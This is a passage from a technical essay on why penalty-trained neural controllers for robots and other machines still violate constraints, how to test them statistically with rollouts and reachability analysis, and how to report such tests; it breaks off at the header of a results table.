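The best general defence of penalties needs neither convexity nor multipliers. Polevoy, Capalongo and colleagues (2026), in *RL-Guided PAC-NMPC for Probabilistically-Safe Perception-Based Navigation in Unknown Environments*, give a version of it for robots that learn to navigate. Let $L(\pi)$ be a policy's expected total cost from a given state and $C(\pi)$ its expected total violation, neither of which is ever negative. If $\pi_w$ has the lowest penalised cost and $\pi_s$ is any other policy, then

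$$L(\pi_w)+w\,C(\pi_w)\ \le\ L(\pi_s)+w\,C(\pi_s).$$

Dropping $L(\pi_w)$ and dividing by $w$ gives

$$C(\pi_w)\ \le\ C(\pi_s)+\frac{L(\pi_s)}{w}.$$

Therefore, if some policy $\pi_s$ has no violations and a finite cost, a large enough weight makes the optimal policy's expected violation as small as the designer likes. The argument covers both linear and squared penalties, provided that $C$ is the sum of the quantity that training penalises.

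The weight needed depends on the cost of the safe policy. If that cost is 500, a weight of 1,000 guarantees only that the expected violation is at most 0.5, and guaranteeing at most 0.01 requires a weight of 50,000. For the *CAffNet* robot, the controller without violations had an average cost of about 862,000, so a weight of 100 guarantees only that the total residual is at most about 8,620, which is too loose to be useful. The bound is usually pessimistic because it treats the penalised policy's own cost as zero.

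The guarantee holds for only one state at a time, and states that need a long detour require larger weights because their safe policies have a higher cost. In some states, such as when a robot is already too close to a wall to stop, no safe policy exists. A small expected violation also still allows some violations. Polevoy and colleagues say that the optimal policy is not guaranteed to satisfy the constraints.

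This last point matters more when outcomes are random. Suppose each collision adds 1,000 to the cost. A route with a 1 per cent risk of a collision then has an expected penalty of 10, so the optimal policy will take it if the safe detour's other costs are 11 higher. If outcomes were certain, any route with a collision would incur the full 1,000, and the policy would take the detour. When every available route carries some risk, no weight is large enough to rule out collisions, and each increase may make the policy more cautious. This may be partly why penalty weights are so hard to choose.

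A designer can get from a small violation to none by adding a margin. Chatzikiriakos, Wabersich and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Soft Constrained MPC Value Functions*, scale every state limit to 1 and then penalise the plan for exceeding $1-\eta$. A state beyond the true limit exceeds the tightened one by more than $\eta$, so with a linear penalty of weight $\rho$ it adds more than $\eta\rho$ to the total. They prove that the true constraints hold on every trajectory that starts where the tightened problem has a solution, provided that

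$$\eta\,\rho\ \ge\ V_{\max}+4\hat\varepsilon.$$

Here $V_{\max}$ is an upper bound on the lowest total cost from any of those starting states, and $\hat\varepsilon$ is an upper bound on the error of the learned function that predicts this cost. If the margin is 5 per cent, $V_{\max}$ is 100 and $\hat\varepsilon$ is 1, the weight must be at least 2,080.

The proof also assumes that the controller never leaves the region where the softened problem has a solution, and that the cost outside the tightened limits is large compared with the error. Unlike the policies in the robot experiments, the controller that Chatzikiriakos and colleagues study tries out possible commands at each step and picks the one with the lowest predicted total. Still, they show that a penalty can support a guarantee if the designer knows the largest cost and the largest error. The robot experiments report neither for their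 penalised networks.

A penalty weight that sounds large may not prevent violations. Polevoy and colleagues trained policies for a model car with a laser scanner, using a penalty of 1,000 for each step in violation. In simulation, the policies still broke the constraints in 7 per cent of trials among scattered obstacles and 16 per cent of trials with dead ends. The weight could have been too small, a small risk of violation could have been worth taking under the penalised cost, or training could have stopped short of the optimum.

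## What errors does training a network add?

The policy with the lowest penalised cost may be safe, for example because the designer used a linear penalty with a weight above every multiplier, or a squared penalty on a slightly tightened limit. A trained network can still violate the constraint, because training only approximates that policy.

Comparing the trained network with a controller that satisfies the constraint can show that training is at fault. If the safe controller has a lower penalised cost on the same starting states, it is better under the training objective, and training failed to find anything as good. If its penalised cost is higher, the comparison is inconclusive, because the safe controller may simply be a poor one. In the *CAffNet* experiment, the colliding network's penalised cost was about half that of the controller without violations, so the comparison gives no evidence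 of a training failure.

### Small errors at the edge of the safe set

The optimal path around an obstacle usually touches it, like a string pulled tight around a post. Along that stretch, the constraint function $g$ is exactly zero. A network that reproduces the path with small errors, equally likely in either direction, will violate the constraint about half the time there.

A larger network does not solve this. A large enough network can match any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as we like, by the universal approximation theorem. But Min and Azizan point out that a network that closely approximates a safe function may still break the constraint, especially where the function barely satisfies it. If the best command and the limit are both 1, a network with errors of up to 0.001 may output 1.001. Reducing the errors makes the violations smaller, but they may still happen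 just as often.

Daneshvar Garmroodi and Drgoňa show that a close copy of a safe policy can fail badly. They trained a network with a penalty to steer a point round the disc of radius 1.5. It had no violations in 500 test runs, but cleared the disc by only 0.06 in squared distance, or about 0.02 units. They then fitted a twelve-term formula to the network's commands. On the states that the network visited, their commands differed by at most 0.08, yet the formula entered the disc in 60.8 per cent of runs and at worst came within 0.8 units of its centre. The formula's small errors led it to states that the network had never visited, where the commands differed by up to 0.35. Their error bound would have guaranteed the copy's safety only if the network had cleared the disc by at least 0.32 units.

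The same formula performed much better when Daneshvar Garmroodi and Drgoňa trained its twelve terms directly on the penalised objective. Only one run in 500 violated the constraint, with a residual of 0.01.

Imitating safe examples has the same weakness. In *ActSafeGuard* (2026), the researchers set position limits for a simulated robot at the extremes of its training demonstrations, so every demonstration satisfied them. They then trained two large robot-control models on those demonstrations, without a penalty. In environments like those used for training, one model satisfied the limits at only 51 per cent of steps and the other at only 23 per cent, averaged over four tasks.

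To detect approximation error, an engineer can find the steps at which a solver's best path lies exactly on the limit and record the network's value of $g$ there. Values clustered on both sides of zero suggest approximation error, and the cluster should narrow with a larger network or longer training. The engineer needs signed values because the residual is zero for every safe value of $g$.

### No gradient on the safe side

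The penalty is zero at every safe state, whether the robot is a millimetre or a metre from the limit, so its gradient is zero too and nothing in the objective rewards keeping a margin. The cost often keeps falling as the robot approaches the limit.

If the machine whose cost falls at a rate of 2 per unit at its limit has a linear penalty with a weight of 100, and gradient descent uses a step size of 0.001, each update on the safe side moves the machine about 0.002 towards the limit. Once it crosses, the next update moves it back by about 0.098, and it needs about 49 more updates to reach the limit again. The machine is therefore in violation after about one update in 50, and whether the finished controller is safe depends on when training stops.

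A network reaches a similar balance across states. Suppose that its outputs scatter around their average by a fixed amount and that training can only shift the average. Moving every output slightly towards the limit lowers the cost in all states, at a rate equal to the multiplier $\lambda$, but raises the penalty only in the states that are in violation, at a rate of $w$. Training settles where the two effects cancel:

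$$\text{share of states in violation}=\frac{\lambda}{w}.$$

With a multiplier of 2, a weight of 4 is enough for a perfect optimiser, but this network still violates the constraint in half the states. Reducing that share to 1 per cent requires a weight of 200. The penalty creates some margin on average only because some outputs still violate the constraint. In practice, training can also reduce the scatter, so the formula describes the errors that remain once the scatter stops shrinking.

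A logarithmic barrier has the opposite gap, because it pushes the policy away from the limit only while the policy is safe or very nearly so. *An Integrated Architecture for Data-Efficient Real-Time Neural Imitation* (2026) set the barrier to zero outside the safe range and found that training became unstable, because unsafe outputs received no gradient from it. The paper added a quadratic penalty to supply one. Other papers start the penalty before the limit. *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (2026), for example, starts it at 70 per cent of the limit.

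The smallest clearance in each test rollout shows whether training has built a margin. Training has not built one if most rollouts are free of violations but their smallest clearances are just above zero. Testing several versions of the network saved near the end of training would also show whether the policy keeps crossing the limit and coming back as training continues.

### Large weights and unstable training

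The formula $\lambda/w$ gives a reason to choose a large weight, but large weights make training harder. With a squared penalty, the machine's objective has a curvature of 2 on the safe side and $2(1+w)$ on the unsafe side. If the step size is above $1/(1+w)$, every update from the unsafe side overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it than before, so the machine never settles at the minimum.

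The smaller step size slows progress on the rest of the loss. Suppose the machine also has to bring a second coordinate $y$ to zero, which adds a term $y^2$ to the loss, and that the constraint does not affect $y$. Halving $y$ takes at least 35 updates when the weight is 100 and about 3,500 when it is 10,000. Such a problem is ill-conditioned, meaning that its curvature is far greater in some directions than in others.

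Large penalty weights also make the gradient noisy. Suppose 1 per cent of training runs violate a constraint, the penalty has a slope of 1,000 in those runs, and each update averages over 100 runs. About 37 per cent of batches contain no violation, so their gradient comes only from the cost, which has a slope of 2. In a batch with one violation, the penalty adds a slope of 10 in the opposite direction. Successive updates therefore often point in opposite directions, and the larger ones come mostly from the penalty. According to *CSPO*, large penalty coefficients can increase the variance of the gradient and make the policy too conservative.

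### The Essex study of soft barriers

*Neurocontrol for fixed-length trajectories in environments with soft barriers* (Fairbank, Prokhorov and colleagues, 2025) examines how steep penalties affect backpropagation through time. The study replaces walls in a simulator with soft barriers, which penalize a vehicle for driving through them but don't stop it.

If hitting a wall ends the run, the policy can alternate endlessly during training between clipping a corner and clearing it, because the gradient changes abruptly when the path touches the wall. The policy can also learn to crash early if every further step would add a penalty. Fairbank and colleagues therefore run every simulation for a fixed time, even if the vehicle hits something.

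Their first task is a car that drives at constant speed round a circular road, with its edges 3 units from the centreline. The policy earns a reward for distance covered. At a distance $x$ from the centreline, the penalty per second is

$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{|x|}{1.5}-1\right)^8,$$

which starts halfway to the edge. An untrained car that drives straight ahead for the full 60 seconds ends about 51 units from the centreline.

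| Distance from centreline | Penalty per second | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (edge of the road) | 1 | 5.3 |
| 6 | 6,561 | 11,664 |
| 51 | 1.4 trillion | 230 billion |

With this penalty, none of the ten training runs solved the task. After 800 updates, the cars still drove off the road or stuck to its sides.

The largest gradients came from the steps at which the car was already far off the road, so the earlier steps, where better steering could have kept the car on the road, contributed little to the total.

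The researchers' optimiser, Adam, made matters worse. Adam is a common form of gradient descent that divides each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes. With its usual settings, if the first gradient is a million times the normal size, the updates are still nearly 30,000 times too small 800 updates later, so learning seems to freeze. Adam was not the only problem, because an optimiser that doesn't divide by past gradient sizes also did much better once the researchers made the penalty less extreme.

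One of the two remedies tried is a smooth cap on the penalty, which replaces a penalty $c$ with $k\tanh(c/k)$. This is close to $c$ when $c$ is small and never exceeds $k$. With $k = 20$, all ten cars learned to drive round the inside of the bend.

The other remedy, gradient clipping, limits the size of the gradient each time it passes back one time step. It worked for limits from 0.01 to 100. Clipping only the final gradient with respect to the network's weights did much worse at every setting, because the hopeless late steps still determined that gradient's direction.

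The cap changes the objective, since going far off the road now adds hardly any more penalty than going moderately far. In this task the car can earn at most about 1.4 per second for distance, so a penalty of 20 still makes leaving the road a bad choice, but a much lower cap might not. Clipping keeps the objective, but the updates no longer follow its true gradient, so the usual convergence guarantee doesn't hold. On a second track with sharper bends, clipping worked better than the cap.

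The other two tasks gave similar results. When the policy had to balance a pole on a cart, both remedies made success more consistent, and clipping helped more. When it had to make the currents in a power converter follow changing targets, a fourth-power penalty on the tracking error left an average error of about 75, compared with about 1 for a cap that kept a slight slope. A completely flat cap failed because it gave the policy no gradient far from the target.

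Fairbank and colleagues report tracking error, distance driven and balancing time, but not cumulative violation. Their study is good evidence that a steep penalty can stop a policy from learning to avoid violations, but it doesn't show how much violation remains when learning succeeds.

An engineer can check for this failure by recording the gradients of the cost and the penalty separately at each time step. If the penalty's gradient is thousands of times larger than the cost's and comes mostly from steps after the controller lost control, increasing the penalty's weight will probably make training worse.

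### Stopping in an unsafe local minimum

Gradient descent only moves downhill, so it can stop at a point that violates the constraint even when a safe point has a lower total. In the earlier problem of minimising $\cos x$ subject to $\sin x\le 0.5$, the unsafe point $x=\pi/2$ remains a local minimum at every weight of the violation penalty. At a weight of 10, the safe solution has a far lower total, but gradient descent still ends at $\pi/2$ if it starts above about 84 degrees.

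A path aimed through the centre of a round obstacle presents a different difficulty. Put the disc of radius 1.5 at the origin and let the path run along the $x$-axis. At a point $(x,y)$ inside the disc, the residual is

$$r=2.25-x^2-y^2,\qquad \frac{\partial r}{\partial y}=-2y.$$

Points on the axis have $y=0$, so the sideways gradient there is zero, and going left is as good as going right. The gradient only moves points along the path, towards the near or far edge of the disc, so the path may end up jumping across the disc in one long step.

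This straight path need not be a true local minimum. Suppose the path has fixed ends and one free point, at $(0,y)$, and its cost is the sum of the squared lengths of its two steps. With a linear penalty, the part of the total that depends on $y$ is $(2-w)y^2$ while the point is inside the disc. The straight path is a minimum if $w$ is below 2, but if $w$ is above 2, any small sideways nudge grows until the point leaves the disc. A heavy enough penalty therefore leaves only a perfectly symmetrical path stuck, although others may start to move very slowly.

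More complicated obstacles can trap a path even when they are not perfectly symmetric. *Histo-Planner* (2025), a planner for small drones, describes a path caught between obstacles that form an hourglass shape and push it from both sides. In *FOCI* (2025), which plans paths through scenes built from small blurred ellipsoids, a path that collides with a wall can get stuck there because the gradients inside the wall do not lead it out.

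A neural controller has a further problem because one network has to handle many starting states. *A Distributed Model Predictive Control Framework for Road-Following Formation Control* (2016) notes that a single obstacle in the middle of a road gives an optimiser two separate families of paths, one on each side. Its planner avoids the choice by treating each obstacle as part of the nearer side of the road.

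Suppose instead that a network learns to pass on the left from starts on the left and on the right from starts on the right. If its path changes continuously with the start and every path reaches the far side of the obstacle, the path from some start in between must go through it. Training can narrow this band of unsafe starts by making the network respond more sharply, but it can't remove the band while the policy uses both sides. Sending every path around the same side would remove it. But as training moved the band across the starts on one side, the detours from those starts would raise the cost, while the penalty would hardly fall until the band had passed the last of them.

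Retraining from several random initializations helps detect local minima, because the amount of violation often differs widely between runs. A split between left and right would appear as a narrow spike in a plot of the worst residual against the starting position.

### Starts and disturbances that training did not cover

A network can also meet its constraints on every training case and violate them on a new one. Tabas and Zhang (2021) give an early example in *Computationally Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power Systems*. They simulated a small electricity grid with three generators, three randomly varying loads, and three controllable sources such as batteries. The controller had to keep each generator's rotor angle deviation within 0.1 radians.

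Tabas and Zhang trained a network by reinforcement learning for 200 episodes of 100 steps each, with a linear penalty whose weight they tuned by hand. The largest angle deviation exceeded the limit early in training and was within it by the end, but the same policy exceeded the limit again in testing. The violations were avoidable, because a second network that could only output safe commands stayed within the limit from the same starting states and under the same disturbances.

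Tabas and Zhang attribute the failure partly to the limited number of disturbances seen in training, and also mention the difficulty of choosing the weight. Their experiment can't separate these causes. Each point on the curve of training violations comes from a different policy in a single episode, so the final policy may never have faced most of the disturbances on that curve. They plot one example, which shows that such a failure can happen but not how often.

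Newer results qualify this finding. Daneshvar Garmroodi and Drgoňa tested a penalty-trained network that had trained on 2,000 scenarios, and it had no violations in 500 new ones. Its task was much easier, though, because each command moved the point directly and there were no random disturbances.

Wu and Drgoňa found that violations became rarer as the number of training samples grew. In one experiment, they trained policies to stabilise an unstable system with two state variables and tested them from 1,000 new starting states. After training on 50 starting states, 3.6 per cent of the test runs failed to settle, and many of the states in those runs diverged severely. After training on 100, no test run broke the constraints. These policies had extra training with a barrier-based loss. Policies trained only with the standard penalty violated the constraints more often.

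Their theory explains why a margin matters for new starts. If a policy satisfies the barrier condition at a training state by a margin $m$, and that margin changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the condition also holds at every state within

$$\epsilon=\frac{m}{L}.$$

With a margin of 0.1 and $L=5$, satisfying the constraint at the training state guarantees that it also holds at every state within a distance of 0.02. With no margin, the guarantee covers only the training state itself. Halving the margin halves the distance, so covering the same region takes about four times as many samples in two dimensions and about 4,000 times as many in twelve, the number of state variables in Wu and Drgoňa's simulated quadcopter.

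More samples of the same kind do not help if the system changes. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) trained eight algorithms to recommend insulin doses and meals to simulated people with diabetes. Each policy learned from a single patient. The targets included keeping blood glucose in the normal range more than 80 per cent of the time and keeping a measure of clinical risk below 5.

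Seven of the eight algorithms met both targets on average for the training patients, but none did for patients they had not seen, and those seven lost between 8 and 13 percentage points of time in range. The eighth did badly on both groups. Most of these algorithms adjust a multiplier or project their updates instead of using a fixed penalty, so the study confirms the pattern Tabas and Zhang saw but doesn't measure it for fixed penalties. It also tests a harder kind of generalisation, because the new patients respond differently to insulin.

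An engineer can separate these cases by freezing the trained policy and testing it on the starting states and disturbances used in training, then on new ones drawn in the same way, and then on a system with changed properties. If the policy violates the constraint in the first test, the cause lies in the objective or the optimisation. Violations that first appear in the second test suggest that the training sample was too small, and those that first appear in the third suggest that the policy depends on conditions that no longer hold.

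## How much does a set of clean rollouts prove?

Suppose an engineer freezes a trained policy, runs it from 100 new starting states and finds no violations. The policy's violation rate, the share of all possible runs that break the constraint, could still be as high as 3 per cent.

### The limit after a clean test

If the violation rate is $p$ and the rollouts are independent, all $n$ of them are clean with probability $(1-p)^n$. With a rate of 3 per cent and 100 rollouts, this probability is 0.048, so about one such policy in twenty would pass the test by luck. The upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is the rate at which a clean test has a probability of exactly 5 per cent:

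$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

After n independent rollouts without a violation, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the violation rate is about 3/n, where 3 is roughly the negative natural logarithm of 0.05. The limit is about 0.3 per cent after 1,000 clean rollouts, and showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. Daneshvar Garmroodi and Drgoňa ran their penalty-trained network 500 times without a violation, so it could still have a violation rate of up to about 0.6 per cent.

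Extra confidence is fairly cheap. The 3 becomes 4.6 at 99 per cent confidence and 13.8 at 99.9999 per cent.

In the formula, $n$ is the number of rollouts, not time steps, because neighbouring steps are far from independent. For a thousand rollouts of 50 steps, $n$ is 1,000. If the simulator has no randomness, starting from the same state a thousand times gives the same run each time, so $n$ is 1.

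The formula also assumes that the engineer tests one policy. If the engineer tests ten versions, each has a chance of passing by luck, and the limit that holds for all ten at once is $\ln(10/0.05)/n$, or about $5.3/n$.

### When some rollouts break the constraint

If $k$ of the $n$ rollouts violate the constraint, the upper limit is the rate at which $k$ or fewer violations would have a probability of 5 per cent:

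$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}p^j(1-p)^{n-j}=0.05.$$

| Violating rollouts | Approximate limit | With 1,000 rollouts | With 30,000 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $3.00/n$ | 0.30% | 0.010% |
| 1 | $4.74/n$ | 0.47% | 0.016% |
| 3 | $7.75/n$ | 0.77% | 0.026% |
| 10 | $16.96/n$ | 1.7% | 0.057% |

One violation in 1,000 rollouts raises the upper limit on the violation rate only from 0.30 to 0.47 per cent. But it proves that the rate is not zero, which matters if the constraint must always hold.

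### Limits on the size of violations

A clean test constrains the mean cumulative violation much less. Suppose a policy has a cumulative violation of 1,000 in one of every 1,000 rollouts, on average, and zero in the rest. Its true mean is 1, but 37 per cent of tests with 1,000 rollouts would include no bad run and give a mean of zero. If the bad run's violation were a million instead, the true mean would be 1,000, and those tests would still give a mean of zero.

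A clean test therefore limits the mean only if the engineer knows the largest cumulative violation, $B$, that one rollout can have. The mean is then at most $3B/n$. For example, a point robot can't be more than 0.5 m inside a round obstacle of radius 0.5 m, so over 50 steps its depths add up to at most 25 m. After 1,000 clean rollouts, the mean is at most 0.075 m. This calculation isn't possible for the barrier condition in Min and Azizan's experiment because they give no limit on the robot's acceleration.

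The alternative is to bound how often new rollouts exceed a given value, which doesn't require a known maximum. Karg, Alamo and Lucia (2019), in *Probabilistic performance validation of deep learning-based robust NMPC controllers*, compute one value for each rollout, such as its peak residual or its average violation. They sort these values and discard a preset number of the largest. By the same binomial formula, a new rollout has only a small probability of exceeding the largest remaining value. If the worst peak in 1,000 rollouts is 2 cm and the engineer discards nothing, then at 95 per cent confidence at most 0.3 per cent of new rollouts will exceed 2 cm, though those may exceed it by any amount.

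Karg and colleagues use the example of a kite that tows a boat. The kite must stay at least 100 m high, although it performs best close to that height. They trained four networks to imitate a predictive controller, raising the controller's minimum height by a different margin for each, and simulated all four in the same 1,388 random 60-second scenarios. A network passed if, with 99.9999 per cent confidence, it would let the kite drop below 100 m in at most 2 per cent of runs. With 1,388 runs, that allows up to three violations.

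| Margin | Runs without a violation | Lowest height in the fourth-worst run | Average thrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 660 | 98.3 m | 227.5 kN |
| 2 m | 1,380 | 99.7 m | 226.0 kN |
| 4 m | 1,385 | 100.3 m | 224.2 kN |
| 6 m | 1,387 | 101.8 m | 222.2 kN |

The networks with margins of 4 and 6 metres passed. The one with a 2-metre margin failed, with eight violations in 1,388 runs. Taken alone, that result puts its violation rate below about 1.0 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. It failed because the test required far more confidence than that, so the failure does not mean that its rate is above 2 per cent.

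### Testing a copy of a predictive controller

Engineers can also test a network that imitates a predictive controller by measuring how closely it copies the original. *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees* (Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues, 2018) describes a controller for a simulated chemical reactor that satisfies its constraints even if every command is wrong by up to 0.0051. A network that stays within this error throughout a run must satisfy the constraints too.

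The network's commands stayed within the permitted error of the other controller's in 99.87 per cent of 34,980 runs. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of independent quantities between 0 and 1 is likely to be from its true mean. Here it allows for an error of 0.87 percentage points, so with 99 per cent confidence the network satisfies the constraints from at least 99 per cent of starts. The whole procedure, including generating 1.6 million training examples, took about 500 hours on a four-core computer.

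Hoeffding's inequality gives a looser bound than necessary when almost every run passes. About 45 of the same runs failed, and from that count the binomial formula puts the failure rate below 0.18 per cent at the same confidence. With that formula, about 840 runs with no more than two failures would have been enough for the original guarantee.

*Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees* (2026) instead uses the empirical Bernstein inequality, which accounts for how much the results vary. After 1,000 clean runs, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95 per cent confidence is 4.3 per cent with the version of Hoeffding's inequality that Hertneck and colleagues use, 0.86 per cent with the Bernstein inequality and 0.30 per cent with the binomial formula.

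The 2026 experiment also shows how cautious an indirect test can be. The network stayed within its permitted error in only 91 per cent of 100,000 runs, so at 99.999 per cent confidence the guarantee leaves out up to 9.5 per cent of starting states. Yet a direct count found no violations in 500,000 runs, which puts the violation rate below 0.0023 per cent at the same confidence. The closest run came within 0.000015 of a state limit, although it may have started there. However, a network that passes the indirect test is also covered by a proof of stability.

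Counting violations directly also takes less computation, because it doesn't require solving the original optimisation problem at every state. *Learning practically stabilizing output-feedback nonlinear controllers* (2026) applies the method of Karg and colleagues to another simulated reactor. None of its 150,000 runs violated the state constraints, so with 99.9999 per cent confidence the violation rate is at most 1 in 10,000. The runs had 80 steps each, so the test needed 12 million commands. The network can compute them in about 11 minutes, while the controller it imitates would take about 27 days.

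All these limits assume that the engineer fixes the number of runs in advance. Hertneck and colleagues add runs until the network passes or they reach a maximum, which gives the network several chances to pass by luck. *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees* reduces this problem by requiring the network to pass again on a fresh sample.

### What happens between time steps

A simulator usually checks the constraint only at its time steps. Suppose that a robot moves at 3 m/s past a round obstacle of radius 0.5 m, and that the simulator checks its position every 0.1 seconds. Two successive positions are then 0.3 m apart. If both are exactly on the obstacle's edge, both residuals are zero. But the midpoint of the straight path between them is only

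$$\sqrt{0.5^2-0.15^2}\approx 0.477\ \text{m}$$

from the centre, so the robot passes 2.3 cm inside the obstacle. A wall less than 0.3 m thick could fall entirely between two checks.

Shortening the time step helps, but adding rollouts doesn't, because they all have the same gaps between checks. If the system moves a distance $s$ between checks, it can enter an obstacle of radius $R$ to a depth of about $s^2/8R$ without being detected, so halving the time step reduces this depth to about a quarter, or 0.6 cm here.

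If the path may curve between checks, the engineer can use the robot's top speed instead. To touch an obstacle between two checks, the robot must travel at least its clearance at the first check plus its clearance at the second. If it can travel at most $s$ in one step, a clearance of more than $s/2$ at every check, or 15 cm in this example, therefore rules out contact.

### Starts and conditions that the test did not draw

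The $3/n$ limit applies to the distribution from which the engineer drew the starts, disturbances and model parameters. If a dangerous kind of start is ten times as common in use as in the test, violations from such starts will be ten times as common too. More generally, if no condition is more than $c$ times as likely in use as in the test, the violation rate in use is at most $c$ times the rate in the test. With $c=10$, 1,000 clean rollouts support a limit of 3 per cent instead of 0.3 per cent. If the machine meets conditions that had no chance of appearing in the test, the rollouts don't support any limit on the violation rate in use.

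Karg and colleagues checked how much this mattered for their kite. They retested the network with the 4-metre margin, drawing the starting angles, average wind speed and glide ratio from three other distributions. It violated the height limit in one, one and three of the 1,388 runs, so it would have passed each time. But with a long-tailed distribution, which sometimes produced values outside the original range, the fourth-worst run stayed only 4 cm above the limit, compared with 32 cm in the original test.

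Engineers can run similar tests with moved or enlarged obstacles, noisier sensors, weaker brakes or longer delays. The late-braking robot, for example, passes every contact test until one includes a delay of 0.1 seconds. Each changed condition needs its own count and limit.

### Searching for failures

Random starts are an inefficient way to find rare failures. If one start in 10,000 leads to a violation, an engineer needs about 30,000 random rollouts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one. A directed search, called falsification, uses the result of each rollout to choose the next. It might move the start and the disturbances in whatever direction reduces the smallest clearance. S-TaLiRo is an established tool for this, and *RampoNN* (2025) uses reachability analysis to guide the search.

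When a policy passes an obstacle on the left from some starts and on the right from others, a good target for testing is the band of starts in between that lead to collisions. Suppose two starts 1 m apart lead to opposite sides, and the band between them is 1 mm wide. A thousand random starts between the two would all miss the band 37 per cent of the time. The engineer could instead test the midpoint, keep the half whose ends still lead to opposite sides, and repeat. Ten halvings shrink the interval to less than 1 mm, which is too short to contain the band, so the policy must have collided from one of the ten midpoints.

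A failure found by search is real, at least in the simulator, however unlikely its starting state. But a search that finds no failures does not support the $3/n$ limit, because it did not draw its starting states at random. The engineer should report the search result separately.

### Bounding every trajectory from a region

Reachability analysis starts from a region of states, such as a small box, and computes a set that contains every state the system can reach from that region. If this set misses the obstacle, no start in the region leads to a collision within the time covered. If it overlaps the obstacle, the result is inconclusive, because the computed set usually includes states the system cannot reach.

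Basic interval arithmetic can overestimate the range of a robot's positions because it treats the position and the controller's command as unrelated. Suppose that the position $x$ is between 1.0 and 1.2, and that the controller changes it by $-0.5x$ at each step. The next position is then between 0.5 and 0.6. Interval arithmetic subtracts any number between 0.5 and 0.6 from any number between 1.0 and 1.2, which gives a range of 0.4 to 0.7. The true range has shrunk from 0.2 to 0.1 wide, but the computed range has grown to 0.3. After ten steps, the true range is about 0.0002 wide and the computed one is about 11.5 wide.

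Vlantis, Bridgeman and Zavlanos (2021), in *Failing with Grace*, use interval arithmetic to limit the size of violations across a workspace. They simulate a rectangular robot in two rooms joined by a corridor, and train a network to imitate 500 safe paths. They then divide the possible positions and headings into boxes, with smaller boxes near the walls. For each box, they compute a range that contains all the network's commands, then use that range to compute a second box that contains every state the robot can reach in one step. The part of this second box outside the safe set limits how far the robot can stray. They add a penalty on that part to the training loss, then retrain the network and refine the boxes 50 times.

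The method assumes a fixed, known workspace and known dynamics. It also needs a rule for computing a box of next states from a box of states and a box of commands. The experiment has no disturbances.

When Vlantis and colleagues tested three networks, retraining reduced the total volume of reachable states outside the safe set by 84.6, 54.4 and 30.9 per cent, and raised the imitation loss by 6 to 7 per cent. These volumes are upper limits, so some of the reduction may come from tighter estimates instead of safer behaviour. The first network needed 6,990 adaptive boxes after the first refinement, compared with at least 14,000 boxes for a uniform grid.

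None of the three volumes fell to zero. If one had, the robot could not have left the safe set in one step from any state in it, and so could never have left. Because some overlap remained, the limit covers only a single step, and small violations could add up over several steps. Vlantis, Bridgeman and Zavlanos (2023) leave longer trajectories to future work in the conference version. Their procedure also discards any box that still exceeds the permitted overlap at the smallest size, so that tolerance holds only for the remaining boxes.

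Their formula for how far the robot's body can stick out of the workspace when the robot's state is in one of the boxes needs correcting. If the robot's farthest corner is a distance $r$ from its reference point and the heading can be off by $\epsilon$, the published rotation term is $2r^2(1-\cos\epsilon)$. This is a squared distance, and the correct term is its square root, $2r\sin(\epsilon/2)$. For $r=0.5$ m and the first network's smallest boxes, which are 0.1 m wide and span $0.2\pi$ radians of heading, the rotation term rises from 10 to 31 cm. The published allowance for sideways movement is also twice as large as necessary. With both corrections, the total rises from 38 to 45 cm.

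Newer tools track how the command depends on the state, which avoids much of the growth in the interval example. In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, Shen and Chou (2026) combine polynomial approximations of the dynamics, each with a guaranteed error range, with linear bounds on the network's output. Their tool runs on graphics processors and encloses the states both at and between control updates. They use it to plan for a quadrotor and for a robot that pushes objects, and test it on systems with up to 72 dimensions.

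Shen and Chou start from a small box around the current state and look a limited time ahead, so that figure does not mean anyone can check a whole 72-dimensional workspace. Dividing each of the 72 dimensions into just ten parts would produce $10^{72}$ boxes, too many to check. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) still lists this growth with dimension as a weakness of reachability analysis, and tries to reduce the work by also computing backwards from the states of interest.

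For networks that imitate a predictive controller, *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) offers another guarantee that does not rely on random testing. It combines training examples that cover the region densely with a limit on how quickly the commands can change between them. Like reachability analysis, it covers every starting state in the region, however rare, but it holds only if disturbances stay within the assumed range and the model describes the machine correctly. Sampling gives a weaker result, but it works with any simulator, and the number of rollouts it needs does not grow with the number of state variables.

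### A reporting protocol

A report on a simulated safety test should let readers recalculate the limit and see which conditions it covers.

1. Before the test, fix the policy, the constraint function and its units, the numerical tolerance, and the number of rollouts.
2. Describe the distributions of starting states, disturbances and model parameters. Draw new samples that played no part in training or tuning.
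3. Give the number of violating rollouts, the total number of rollouts, and the upper limit on the violation rate with its confidence level. If several policies took the test, say how many.
4. For each constraint, give the mean cumulative violation, the largest peak residual and the smallest clearance. Measure the cost on the same rollouts.
5. State the time step and the greatest distance the machine can travel in one step, and explain how the test rules out violations between checks.
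6. Report tests with changed obstacles, noise, delays or dynamics separately, with a count for each.
7. Describe any directed search: what it varied, how many rollouts it used and the worst case it found.
8. For a reachability result, state the starting region, the time covered, the assumed disturbances and any part of the region that the analysis left out.

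## What reduces the violations, and what rules them out?

If a penalised policy still breaks its constraint, an engineer can change the training or correct the commands before they reach the actuators. Better training usually makes violations rarer and smaller. Correcting the commands can rule them out, but only if certain assumptions about the machine and its model hold.

### Raising the penalty weight

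Giacomelli, Saccani and colleagues (2025) varied the penalty weight from one to a million in *Constrained Performance Boosting Control for Nonlinear Systems*. Their simulated robot has to reach the origin of a plane without hitting a round obstacle or exceeding 0.5 m/s along either axis. They trained each controller on eight random scenarios and tested it on 50 new ones, with 250 steps in each. The violation score is the sum of the squared excess speeds over the 50 test runs. The last row of the table is for ADMM, a training method without a fixed penalty weight.

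| Penalty weight | Cost | Violation score |
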